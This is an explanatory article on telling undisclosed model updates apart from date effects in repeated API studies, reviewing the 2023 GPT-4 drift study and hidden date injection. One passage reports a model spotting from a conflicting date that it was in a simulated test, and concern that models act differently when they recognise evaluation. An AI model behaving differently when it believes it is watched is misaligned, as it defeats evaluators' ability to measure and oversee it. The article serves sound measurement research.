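# Telling undisclosed model updates from date-conditioned behaviour in repeated studies of API models

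## What a repeated measurement of a hosted model observes

A hosted language model is a text-generating system that a company runs on its own servers. Customers don't get a copy of the model. Instead, they send a request to an application programming interface (API), name the model they want, and get text back. The API's address and the model name together make up an *endpoint*. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) distinguish two ways in which researchers use these endpoints. Some study the model itself, for instance by giving it exam questions, and others use it as an instrument, such as to sort interview passages into categories. Both groups need the endpoint to behave consistently over time, or at least to know when its behaviour changes.

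Suppose a researcher sends this prompt to one endpoint twenty times on March 10: "My laptop is from 2021. Should I replace it this year? Answer yes or no." Fourteen answers are yes. On June 10 the researcher sends the same prompt to the same model name twenty times, and nine answers are yes. These numbers are invented, but such shifts are common enough. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to them in 2023 by comparing GPT-4 in March and in June, and Tschisgale and Wulff cite earlier work in which physics solutions generated six weeks apart earned significantly different scores. The researcher in the example changed nothing between the two dates. Following one request through the provider's machines helps show what else could have changed.

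### From request to answer

The servers first split the text into tokens, which OpenAI's *Advanced usage* puts at roughly four characters each in English. The text is usually longer than the question and often begins with a *system message*, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. The researcher can write one, and the provider can also add a *hidden system message* that the researcher doesn't see.

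The tokens then go through a long calculation with the model's *weights*, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that training produced. Out of it comes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula that turns the logit $z_i$ of token $i$ into a probability:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

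$T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If "yes" and "no" are the only serious candidates for the laptop question and the logit of "yes" is higher by 0.85, "yes" has a probability of 70 percent at temperature 1, about 85 percent at 0.5, and nearly 100 percent close to zero. The server draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

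Some APIs also return the *log probability*, or logprob, of the most likely tokens. This is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1, so a "yes" with a probability of 70 percent has a logprob of about −0.36. Logprobs are useful because they give the probabilities directly, whereas an answer is only one sample.

A hosted model runs on a *serving setup*, which includes the chips, the software that does the arithmetic, the router that decides which machine takes a request, and the filters that check text on its way in or out. This setup can affect the output even when the input stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the logprobs they got back fluctuated around an average. They attribute such fluctuations to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch and to differences in the hardware that handles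 successive requests.

### What the model name fixes

Researchers who want a stable model normally pick a *dated snapshot*, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI says snapshots let users lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. The name gpt-4o is an *alias*, which OpenAI can point at a newer snapshot.

Providers often change the model behind some aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four updates to the model behind chat-latest between June and November 2026. Google changes the model behind gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Two waves of a study that use such an alias may well measure different models, but researchers can learn of the change from the provider's announcements.

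The format of a model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from its model names starting with the 4.6 generation.

Providers differ in what they promise about a model served under a fixed name. Anthropic says that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. It also says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change, and that such an update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model behaves differently. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as writing that the company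 never silently changes its API models, with the explicit exception of chatgpt-4o-latest. Sanders was answering suspicions about a price cut, and his assurance covered the model and its weights but did not address the serving setup. Only the providers are in a position to check these promises, since users, as Chauvin and colleagues note, have no practical way to verify that a version-pinned endpoint keeps serving the same model.

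### The answer as a random draw

Tschisgale and Wulff describe each output as a random draw from a probability distribution, which depends on the model snapshot, the settings, the prompt and any hidden system prompts. For the problem of dates it pays to split this a little more finely:

$$y \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, h, d;\ \theta, s)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, and $\sim$ means "is drawn from". The terms to the left of the semicolon are what the model receives, and those to the right are the machinery that processes it. The *stated date* $d$ includes any statement of today's date, whoever wrote it, so $x$ and $h$ stand for the rest of the text.

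| Term | Meaning | Who sets it | What the researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the researcher's messages and settings | the researcher | all of it |
| $h$ | the hidden instructions | the provider | usually nothing |
| $d$ | the stated date | the researcher, the provider or both | only a date that the researcher wrote |
| $\theta$ | the weights | the provider | the model name, and a promise about it |
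| $s$ | the serving setup | the provider | speed, and sometimes a configuration code |

In 2023 OpenAI began to return a configuration code with some answers, in a field named system_fingerprint. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. A new fingerprint is therefore a useful warning, but the researcher can't tell from it whether $\theta$ or $s$ changed. Answers can also differ when the fingerprint stays the same. In OpenAI's demonstration, five requests with the same fingerprint, temperature 0 and the same seed (a number meant to make the random draws repeatable) produced four different texts.

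Researchers can control and observe less of a hosted model than they used to, at least at the top of the market. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tested every endpoint they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found that only 23 percent returned logprobs.

A repeated measurement observes only samples of a model's output, such as a few drawn in March and a few in June. More samples give a more precise estimate of the output distribution, but only if the distribution stays the same while they are collected. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that if a provider changes something halfway through a three-week wave of requests, the average mixes outputs from before and after the change and depends on when the researcher happened to sample.

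### Rival explanations of a difference

The equation yields a short list of things that could have turned fourteen yeses into nine.

- The weights may be new. The provider may have trained the model further, or pointed an alias at its successor.
- The provider may have edited the hidden instructions. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An edit of this kind can change answers overnight with every weight in place.
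- The serving setup may have changed. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company reworked its inference stack (the software that runs the models) so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 percent faster, with the weights unchanged. That September it fixed an image-encoding bug in two GPT-6 models under their existing names, and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.
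- It may be sampling noise. If the chance of a yes was the same in both months, two batches of twenty would still differ by five or more about one time in seven.
- The model may have responded to the date. If something in its input said March 10 the first time and June 10 the second, the laptop was three months older the second time.

OpenAI announced both of the serving changes in that list. An *undisclosed update* is a change to weights, hidden instructions or serving that the provider does not announce for the endpoint being studied. It produces the same kind of evidence as an announced one.

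Some changes can fit more than one of these explanations. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Chauvin and colleagues count it as a change to the model, while Tschisgale and Wulff discuss it as something a provider might apply to requests at busy hours, which makes it part of serving. Hidden instructions can also fit two explanations. A provider that starts inserting a line with today's date has edited $h$, which is an update. After that, the date advances automatically every midnight, which changes only $d$.

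Several explanations can also be true at once, and the answers alone will not show which ones are. Chauvin and colleagues built a very sensitive test for changed endpoints, but they say it does not distinguish a model update from an infrastructure change.

### What a response to the date is

*Date-conditioned behaviour* is a difference in output that date information in the input causes, while weights, other instructions and serving stay as they are. In symbols, for two dates $d$ and $d'$, a model shows it on prompt $x$ when

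$$p(\,\cdot \mid x, h, d';\ \theta, s)\ \neq\ p(\,\cdot \mid x, h, d;\ \theta, s)$$

This definition is causal, so it concerns how the answers would change if only the date changed, not how they differed between two months in which many things may have changed. Such an effect is not necessarily a fault, since a model that recommends a new laptop more readily as the stated date advances is probably doing what its user wants. The effect is also specific to a prompt and a model, so a researcher who finds none on arithmetic problems has learned little about laptop advice.

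The definition puts the date in the input because no step in the model's calculation, which uses fixed weights to turn tokens into probabilities, looks up the time. A model does pick up a rough sense of the present from its training text, and without a date in the input it may well answer as though it were still the year in which that text ended. But this guess also comes from the weights. While they stay fixed, an identical input produces the same guess in March and June, so the guess cannot explain a difference between the two. A server may use its clock to seed its random number generator, which affects the particular output drawn but not the probabilities it is drawn from.

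OpenAI's product design is consistent with models learning the time from text. In October 2026, the company added an experimental option called time awareness to its service for building agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks over many steps). The option gives the model periodic reminders of the current time and is off by default.

None of this means that output cannot vary with the real date, the *call date*. Tschisgale and Wulff sent one physics problem to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 every three hours for nearly three months and found daily and weekly rhythms in its scores. Their own messages contained no date. They suspect that the provider handles requests differently when its servers are busy, though they did not show this causally. If they are right, the clock acted on $s$, and the model was responding to nothing. (A hidden line with the date or the time would be another route, and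 from outside nobody can rule it out.)

A model can therefore respond to the date itself only if its input contains text that conveys the date. If there is no such text, the fifth explanation is ruled out. However, the researcher sees $x$ but not $h$, and so may not know whether such text exists.

### The date and the provider move together

If the hidden system message in the laptop study includes the current date, the model receives a March date in the first wave and a June date in the second. Each wave also runs on whatever weights, instructions and servers the provider has at the time. The researcher has no answers from the March model with a June date or from the June model with a March date, so any difference between the two batches that exceeds the noise could come from the date, the provider's changes, or both. The basic confound of repeated studies is that a later call date brings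 both a later stated date, if there is one, and any changes the provider has made in the meantime.

The usual remedies do not remove this confound. Sending twenty thousand requests per wave instead of twenty would nearly eliminate sampling noise but would not help distinguish the other four explanations. Monthly waves would show when the answers changed, but the stated date would still match the call date in every wave. Keeping the prompt identical fixes $x$ but does not control a date that the provider inserts. If the researcher's own script writes the current date into the prompt, the confound is the same, but the researcher can see the date and remove it. Using a dated snapshot makes new weights less likely, if the provider's description is accurate, but hidden instructions, serving and the stated date can still change.

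The confound can hide a real change as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose the June date raises the share of yeses by ten points, because the laptop is older, while a new hidden instruction to discourage needless purchases lowers it by ten. The researcher counts fourteen yeses in both March and June and records the endpoint as stable.

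## The 2023 study of GPT-4 and what its design could show

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known report of a hosted model changing its answers. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI was offering side by side. Its results therefore have a different meaning from repeated measurements of one endpoint, as in the laptop study, and the design removes part of the confound between the date and the provider's changes.

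### Eight tasks and four snapshots

In mid-2023 OpenAI's API offered two dated snapshots each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, one from March and one from June. Chen and colleagues gave all four the same questions. They left the system message at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 so that the answers would vary little. They used one main score for each task, and also recorded response length and a mismatch rate, which is the share of questions on which the March and June versions of a model gave different final answers.

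| Task | Questions | Main score | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 1,000 | correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 500 | correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | answered directly | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | up 2 points |
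| Writing code | 50 | runs as delivered and passes | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| Questions needing several sources | HotpotQA set | exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | exam questions | correct | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (ARC) | 467 | exact match | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

The study's best-known result came from questions about prime numbers. The prompt asked whether a number such as 7937 is prime and told the model to think step by step before answering "[Yes]" or "[No]". This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it often helps because the model can build on the steps it has already written. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its steps, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June version's responses averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]".

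Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the step-by-step instruction. The March version then got 59.6 percent right instead of 84.0, while the June version scored about 50 percent either way. Roughly three-quarters of the 33-point drop between versions was therefore associated with the June version no longer writing out its reasoning.

This is even clearer in the task of counting the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. (Thirteen is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.) Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0 percent in March to 32.0 percent in June. With the instruction, the March version got 83.6 percent right, with responses of more than 2,000 characters, and the June version got 35.2 percent right, with responses of about ten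 characters.

GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction on both tasks. On the primes task, its March version tended to write "No" and then reason, sometimes reaching the opposite conclusion, but the study scored the first answer. The June version reasoned before answering.

Several of the other large shifts also came from the form of the answers. The coding prompt asked for code only, but the June versions put formatting marks around it that display it neatly in a chat window and stop it from running. LeetCode, the website that judged the programs, rejected most of them. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, GPT-4 went from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. On 50 problems that is nine more solved, a gain that two independent batches of that size would show by chance about one time in twelve. The result is therefore weak evidence of improvement, but good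 evidence that GPT-4's ability to program did not fall from 52 percent to 10.

The required format favoured the June version of GPT-4 on questions that needed several sources. For these questions, the model ran inside a program that let it search Wikipedia but could read only replies in a prescribed format. The March version often did not follow this format. In one example, it had found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the program returned an error message. The March version's score of 1.2 percent therefore greatly understates how often it found the answer.

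### Capability and behaviour

The first version of the study, from July 2023, covered only four tasks, and all 500 numbers in its primality test were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 labelled 97.6 percent of them correctly in March and 2.4 percent in June. News outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and many users who already suspected that OpenAI had degraded the model to save money took the numbers as proof. OpenAI denied it, and Zaharia confirmed that the study made no such claim.

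A test made only of primes cannot distinguish a model that checks numbers from one that always answers "prime". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) gave all four snapshots 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Each was the product of two primes and had no factor below 30, so that its last digit would not reveal that it was composite. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these numbers prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four were "equally awful" at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

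Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March version's written reasoning. For 19997, it listed all the primes it would have to try as divisors but did not divide by any of them before stating that none worked. They considered this a pretence of calculation, but acknowledged that the line between checking a number and pretending to check it is unclear.

Their essay distinguishes capability, which is what a model can do under some prompt, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular one. In their account of how companies built chatbots in 2023, capabilities came from pre-training, the expensive first stage that took months. Fine-tuning, which was cheaper and regularly repeated, then shaped behaviour and could bring out or suppress a capability. They would therefore expect a model's behaviour to shift often while its capabilities stay much the same. Kapoor suggested to Scientific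 American that the fine-tuning data after March may have contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have moved the default answer from yes to no, but this is a guess because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the data contained.

Chen and colleagues responded to the criticism in their revised version. They added 500 composites to the 500 primes, which gave the accuracy figures of 84.0 and 51.1 percent, and they cited the essay as reporting similar findings. Their breakdown shows that the June version of GPT-4 called 98.7 percent of the thousand numbers composite. It classified 499 composites correctly but only 12 primes, which is the 2.4 percent accuracy on primes reported in the paper's first version.

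The two teams still seem to disagree about the March version. An accuracy of 84 percent doesn't look awful, and when Chen and colleagues inspected eight randomly chosen responses, they judged the logic mostly sound and the conclusion correct in seven. The choice of composites explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. Answering "composite" for every number that ends in an even digit or a 5, and "prime" for the rest, would score about 84 percent on their test.

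If the March version still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, its overall score implies that it recognised about 70 percent of the composites, barely more than can be identified from the last digit alone. This doesn't show that the model relied on the last digit, and some of its responses contain real divisions with mostly correct quotients. But a score of 84 percent on this mixture is poor evidence that the model could test for primes, so the later fall to 51 percent is poor evidence that it lost that ability.

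The happy-number result is harder to dismiss as a change of guess. In June, GPT-4 nearly always answered that an interval contained no happy numbers or one, which was correct about a third of the time. The March version could hardly have reached 83.6 percent without doing the calculations. The June version may have been able to do them too. Chen and colleagues report no attempt to elicit step-by-step working with a different prompt, so their result establishes a large change in behaviour but not whether the model had lost the capability.

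In the revised study, the researchers looked for a common cause and settled on instruction following. They gave GPT-4 simple instructions that required little knowledge. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June, largely because the June version capitalised the word inside the brackets. When told not to apologise or describe itself as an AI model, its compliance fell from 74 to 19 percent. Results for some other formatting instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, shifted by 4 points or less, though combining two of them could lower the June version's score by as much as 24 points. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, reprinted from the *Harvard Data Science Review* by Price (2024) in *Journal Article*, names weaker instruction following as one common factor behind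 many of the shifts.

For someone who uses a model as an instrument, with one fixed prompt, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about software built on the API, which may break when the model's behaviour changes. Distinguishing behaviour from capability also does not help to identify the cause of a change, because a new version, an edited hidden instruction or a different stated date could each alter behaviour without affecting capability.

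### How often the model disagreed with itself

GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of the opinion questions in both versions, so its response rate barely changed, but the June version picked a different option from the March version on 27 percent of the questions. To find out how much of this difference could be chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. This is a *null test*, which repeats the same measurement on a model believed unchanged. The two March runs differed on 2.8 percent of the questions and the two June runs on 7.0 percent. The difference between the versions was about four times the larger of these figures, so randomness cannot account for most of it.

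Chen and colleagues report this check only for GPT-3.5 and only for the opinion survey. GPT-4's largest drops don't need it, because sampling error on a thousand questions is a few points at most, far less than 33. Smaller results are more doubtful. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, while 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. Random variation would also produce a mixture of corrections and new errors, and its share of the 12.2 percent can't be determined without a second run of the March version on the same exam. For the visual puzzles, even the amount of change is unclear, because Chen and colleagues report in the text that more than 90 percent of the responses stayed the same, but in a caption that more than 60 percent changed.

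The low temperature can also turn a mild preference into a nearly unanimous answer. The June version of GPT-4 called 97.6 percent of the primes composite, usually in a single word. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would answer "No" that often if the logit for "No" were only 0.37 higher than the logit for "Yes". At a temperature of 1, the same difference would produce "No" about 59 percent of the time. The real difference may have been much larger, and it surely varied from number to number. Still, a swing from nearly all yes to nearly all no at this setting does not necessarily mean that the model's underlying probabilities changed nearly as much.

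### Versions or dates

OpenAI served both snapshots at the same time under separate names, so the study compared two published versions, and nobody had to infer a new release from the answers. An undisclosed update would have been, for example, a change to the March snapshot while it kept its name. To look for that, Chen and colleagues would have had to question the March snapshot at two times, well apart, and compare the results. Their null test could have done this if its two runs had been weeks apart, but they don't give the interval.

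The results still mattered to customers who used an alias. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's documentation said the company would update the model behind gpt-3.5-turbo to the latest version. The study therefore measured how large a change these customers could expect from such an update, and the change could be very large for a prompt that depended on format.

It is also unclear when the researchers asked their questions. Scientific American reported that they ran the tests in March and June, but Chen and colleagues give no collection dates. Their tables label the rows "Eval Time", with "Mar-23" and "Jun-23" below, which suggests the time of asking. However, their text describes these as versions that OpenAI "snapshotted" in those months, and the journal abstract refers to the March and June versions. They also released the answers, but their description of the files lists only the model, settings,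 question, reference answer, generated answer and response time, with no collection date.

The contents of the tests give better clues to when the March snapshot was tested. The 500 primes came from a paper on language-model hallucinations that appeared in May 2023, so the snapshot was probably tested on them after that. The composites were absent from the first version of the study in July and were added in the revision, after Narayanan and Kapoor had complained about their absence, so the snapshot was almost certainly tested on them that summer. The revision also added four tasks, including the happy numbers and the opinion survey. The simpler reading is that "March" refers to the model version rather than the test date, although Chen and colleagues could have collected some of the added material earlier and held it back.

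The prompts printed in the study contain no date, and the researchers added no system message that could have included one. They left the system prompt at its default, so the models received whatever OpenAI supplied, which may have been nothing. A hidden line with the date is therefore possible, though nothing in the study points to one. If the calls were all made during a single stretch of the summer, such a line would have given both versions roughly the same date.

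Two critics of the study, Narayanan and Kapoor, provided firmer evidence on this point. They ran all four snapshots after the study's first version came out on July 18, and Chen and colleagues had read their essay by July 31. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore called the March and June versions of GPT-4 within the same two weeks, and the two versions still gave opposite default answers. The critics also reproduced the June version's failure to write out its steps. A three-month difference in the call date, or in any date derived from it, cannot explain these results.

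Sending every question to both snapshots on the same afternoon, in random order, would strengthen the argument further. If OpenAI's servers insert the current date, both versions would receive the same one. A change that OpenAI made in May to the servers or instructions shared by all its models would also apply to both, as would a slow hour on the network. None of these could then produce a difference between the versions by itself. Any difference would have to come from sampling noise, which a second run of each version would measure, or from something specific to one version. The weights are the obvious candidate, but OpenAI could also have given a snapshot its own hidden instructions or serving setup. In the notation of the request, the design holds $x$ and $d$ fixed and compares the combination of $\theta$, $s$ and $h$ that came with each name.

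Running the March and June versions on the same afternoon would not show how either responds to dates. If both were given a date in July, the June version might have answered differently with a date in December, and the March version might not. Testing this requires a crossed design, which varies the stated date separately from the model version.

### ChatLog's smaller shifts

*ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project from the same spring, comes much closer to studying a single endpoint repeatedly. It sent the same thousand questions to the alias gpt-3.5-turbo every day from March 5 to April 9, asking for explanations a five-year-old could follow. It also ran 20 standard benchmarks in late March and compared the scores with those another team had published for ChatGPT's January version.

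On 13 of those 20 benchmarks, the score changed by less than 5 points. The largest change was a fall from 86.5 to 74.9 on recognising humour. Chen and colleagues describe the shifts as small, most of them below 5 percent. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 71.4 to 78.0 percent, while on WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 81.7 to 71.8. The WNLI percentages match 58 and then 51 correct answers out of 71, so the 9.9-point fall is a difference of only seven questions.

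Tu and colleagues attribute the shifts to OpenAI's continued training of ChatGPT. This is plausible, since OpenAI had said it would keep updating the model behind the name they used, but their design can't confirm it. The comparison of January and March answers has the same confound as the laptop study, and the two sets of answers also came from different teams. Tu and colleagues kept the earlier prompts and settings, but the measured shift includes the effect of any remaining difference in how the two teams collected or processed the answers.

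The small shifts in ChatLog are compatible with the large ones for GPT-4, because ChatLog followed a different model over different months and scored the answers differently. When a response was a full sentence instead of the requested label, Tu and colleagues extracted the label with text-matching rules, or by hand where the rules failed. If the model had started adding words around its answers, their scores would hardly have changed. Such additions lowered the score for GPT-4's code from 52 percent to 10 percent, because the website judged the raw output. Chen and colleagues also found changes of under 5 points on the medical exam and the visual puzzles, where the score depended less on such additions.

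## How a date reaches a model called through an API

Many newer models receive the current date even when the researcher leaves it out of the prompt. OpenAI's documentation confirms this for GPT-5.5, but the 2023 study gives no evidence of it for GPT-4. A date can come from the researcher's own text or software, the provider's hidden system message, a template that formats the conversation, or a tool's output. Some of these sources supply the same date in every wave of a study, while others supply the date of the call.

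### Dates added on the researcher's side

A researcher can type "Today is March 10, 2026" into a prompt, and the model receives that same date in every wave. If a script fills in the date instead, the date changes to match the day of each call. Software between the researcher and the API can also add the date. Agno, a framework for building agents, adds the date and time to a model's instructions if the programmer turns on a setting. Fish Audio, which hosts voice agents, has a similar setting and can infer a caller's time zone from the country of the phone number. Agno runs on the researcher's computer, so a log of outgoing requests will show the date it adds. Fish Audio assembles the prompt on its own servers, so its customers have to rely on the documentation to learn what it adds.

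A prompt can also imply the date without stating it. The laptop question mentions a machine from 2021, which implies the year is 2021 or later, and a prompt that mentions a recent election result narrows the range further. If the wording stays the same, these clues can't explain a difference between waves. But a study that asks about the week's news supplies new clues in each wave.

### The hidden date in GPT-5

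OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that eight days later he sent the API the words "current date" and got back "2025-08-15". He then added his own system message telling the model to speak French, and got the same date in French. His message had evidently not replaced whatever supplied the date.

The model is very unlikely to have guessed the date. *TO OPENAI*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes what it presents as the hidden message, which includes a knowledge cutoff of October 2024. Without being given the date, a model with that cutoff would have had to pick the right day out of the roughly 300 that had passed since.

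OpenAI trains its models to rank the company's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Willison presumes that the hidden message has the highest rank. If so, a developer's system message can add to the hidden date but can't reliably override it.

OpenAI had already added a different kind of date, the knowledge cutoff, to an earlier model, gpt-4o mini. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an employee confirmed that the company appended a sentence with the cutoff to the system message, and said the model was more likely to make mistakes about events of the past year without it. The employee also conceded that OpenAI should have documented the addition. The sentence stays the same from day to day, so it can't make June answers differ from March answers unless OpenAI edits it.

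OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* now tells developers to drop the current date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC. It recommends adding a date only when the application needs a different one, such as the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6* don't mention the current date. OpenAI may have kept or removed the hidden date in these models, so researchers have to test for it.

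Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated business. In *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore*, a thread from September 2025, the company complained that the hidden date revealed the simulation to the model. It had told gpt-5-mini that the day was August 10, 2026. In its written reasoning, the model noted that this conflicted with its system date of September 17, 2025, and considered asking whether it should simulate the later date. It then remarked on other artificial features, such as suppliers who accepted every payment and a daily fee that was deducted automatically. Andon Labs worried that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

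An OpenAI employee asked in the thread whether a setting to override the date would help, and said the company would seriously consider one. The employee mainly worried that dozens of small options would together make the API confusing. When Andon Labs asked again, it was told that the API team was mostly in favour but had higher priorities. Someone else suggested replacing the simulation's dates with the real date before each run. Andon Labs had considered this but rejected it because later models would then face a different test.

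OpenAI seems to offer no setting yet for changing or suppressing the hidden date in its two main text interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions. Its changelog lists none up to November 5, 2026. The time-awareness option that OpenAI added to the Agents API in October only supplies more information about the time. An undocumented setting is possible, but developers were still asking for a way to control the date in August 2026.

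### Templates that fill in the date

A model that a researcher runs locally can also receive a date the researcher did not add. The date usually comes from the *chat template*, a small program that combines the system message, the user's question and any earlier replies into the single text that the model reads. Developers distribute the template with the model's weights, and many users never look at its output.

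Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, a family of models with downloadable weights, shows a system message that begins with "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024". In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, the Hugging Face user rstaruch supplied only the system message "You are helpful assistant" and found that the chat template had added a knowledge cutoff date and a current date, July 26, 2024, before it. Meta's Llama team confirmed in a reply that this was intended.

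The template can change while the weights stay the same. In yuchenlin's *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, a user compared two versions of the Llama 3.1 files and found that a recent update had added the dates. Two researchers who downloaded the same weights a few weeks apart could therefore have given the model different text, even if their own code was identical.

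Some versions of the Llama 3 template read the computer's clock and use July 26, 2024 only if no clock function is available, so the result depends on the surrounding software as well as the day. chrisjcundy observed in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?* that a template that inserts the current date makes a model's outputs depend on it in a way that users don't expect. Users can keep the date fixed by setting the Llama templates' `date_string` variable.

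The date given to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can vary with the program that writes the prompt. In OpenAI's documentation of the prompt format, the programmer supplies a conversation start date for the system message. A template line in the code revision *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes (#76)* writes "Current date:" followed by the date on the computer's clock. The software library *chat-prompts 0.35.2* always writes August 6, 2025. A researcher who switches from the clock-based template to this library therefore replaces a date that advances daily with a fixed one, while the model's weights stay the same.

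People who run a model locally can print the finished prompt and see which date it contains. People who call Llama or gpt-oss through a hosting company's API usually send only a list of messages, and the company's servers apply the template. Two hosts can therefore serve the same weights with different dates in the prompt, and a host can change the date by updating its template.

### Tools, files and search results

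A tool can add a date to a model's context even when the model never calls the tool. In August 2026, a developer in Bogotá described such a case in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. The developer told gpt-5.6-luna that it was Thursday, August 13, 10:39 p.m., and asked for the date. Without tools, the model answered August 13, and the request used 61 input tokens. With OpenAI's web search available, the model did not search, but it answered August 14, the UTC date at that hour in Bogotá, and the request used 4,497 input tokens.

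It was already August 14 in UTC. The developer inferred that the search tool came with about 4,400 tokens of hidden text, including the UTC date. The answer did not change when the developer stressed that the local date was authoritative, repeated it after the question, or gave the tool a time zone. The token count strongly supports the inference that there was hidden text, and the changed answer indicates that this text gives the date. A researcher who enables web search in only one wave of a study may therefore give the model the date in that wave alone, even if the model never searches.

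Other tools provide the time deliberately. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option in OpenAI's command-line coding program that puts a UTC timestamp before each request to the model and lets the model check a clock while it works. Files can also carry dates, for instance in log entries, file names or the modification times in a directory listing.

Search results are harder to control because they contain many dates and reflect the web on the day of the search. A participant in Andon Labs' thread pointed out that overriding the stated date would not stop a model from finding current pages. Another argued that inconsistencies in a simulated internet could reveal that the model is being tested. Researchers who need a fixed date can save one set of search results and supply the same text in every wave, but any date the provider adds will still advance.

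### When two dates conflict

A developer tried this approach in February 2026 and described the result in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer's application had to choose the next suitable date for an event from search results collected on a particular day. To keep the test the same on every run, the developer told four models to treat February 6, 2026 as the current date, then asked each to give the date and note any confusion.

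| Model | Date it gave | Explanation in its notes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 | February 6 | it followed the instruction and saw no ambiguity |
| gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 | February 12 | the system message gave this date and outranked the developer |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | February 6 | the system instruction defined the date |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | February 6 | none |

gpt-5-mini answered with the real date. The other three answers are harder to interpret, because a model can follow an instruction about the date either by overriding a hidden date or because it has received no other date. Andon Labs said in 2025 that only OpenAI's API supplied the date, so the Gemini models may have had no conflict to resolve. For gpt-5.2, a reply to the post includes a supposed hidden message with no date line. This would explain why the model complied, but the text may be incomplete. The post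 gives only one answer per model, so it shows that an instruction to freeze the date can fail, but not which models follow one best.

The outcome can also depend on the situation. In Andon Labs' transcript, gpt-5-mini notes a similar conflict and considers whether to go along with the simulated date rather than insisting on the real one. In another forum thread, *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*, a developer advised presenting the extra date as the user's true local date, so that it adds to the hidden one instead of contradicting it. This is sensible, but the developer in Bogotá tried similar wording without success.

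Suppose the laptop study puts "Today is March 10, 2026" in every prompt, on an endpoint that also inserts the real date. The two dates match in the first wave, on March 10, but are three months apart in the June wave. If the model uses the endpoint's hidden date, its answers will still reflect the passage of time. If it uses the researcher's date, freezing that date creates a new difference between the waves, because the model receives contradictory dates in June but not in March. It may use some of its reasoning to address the contradiction.

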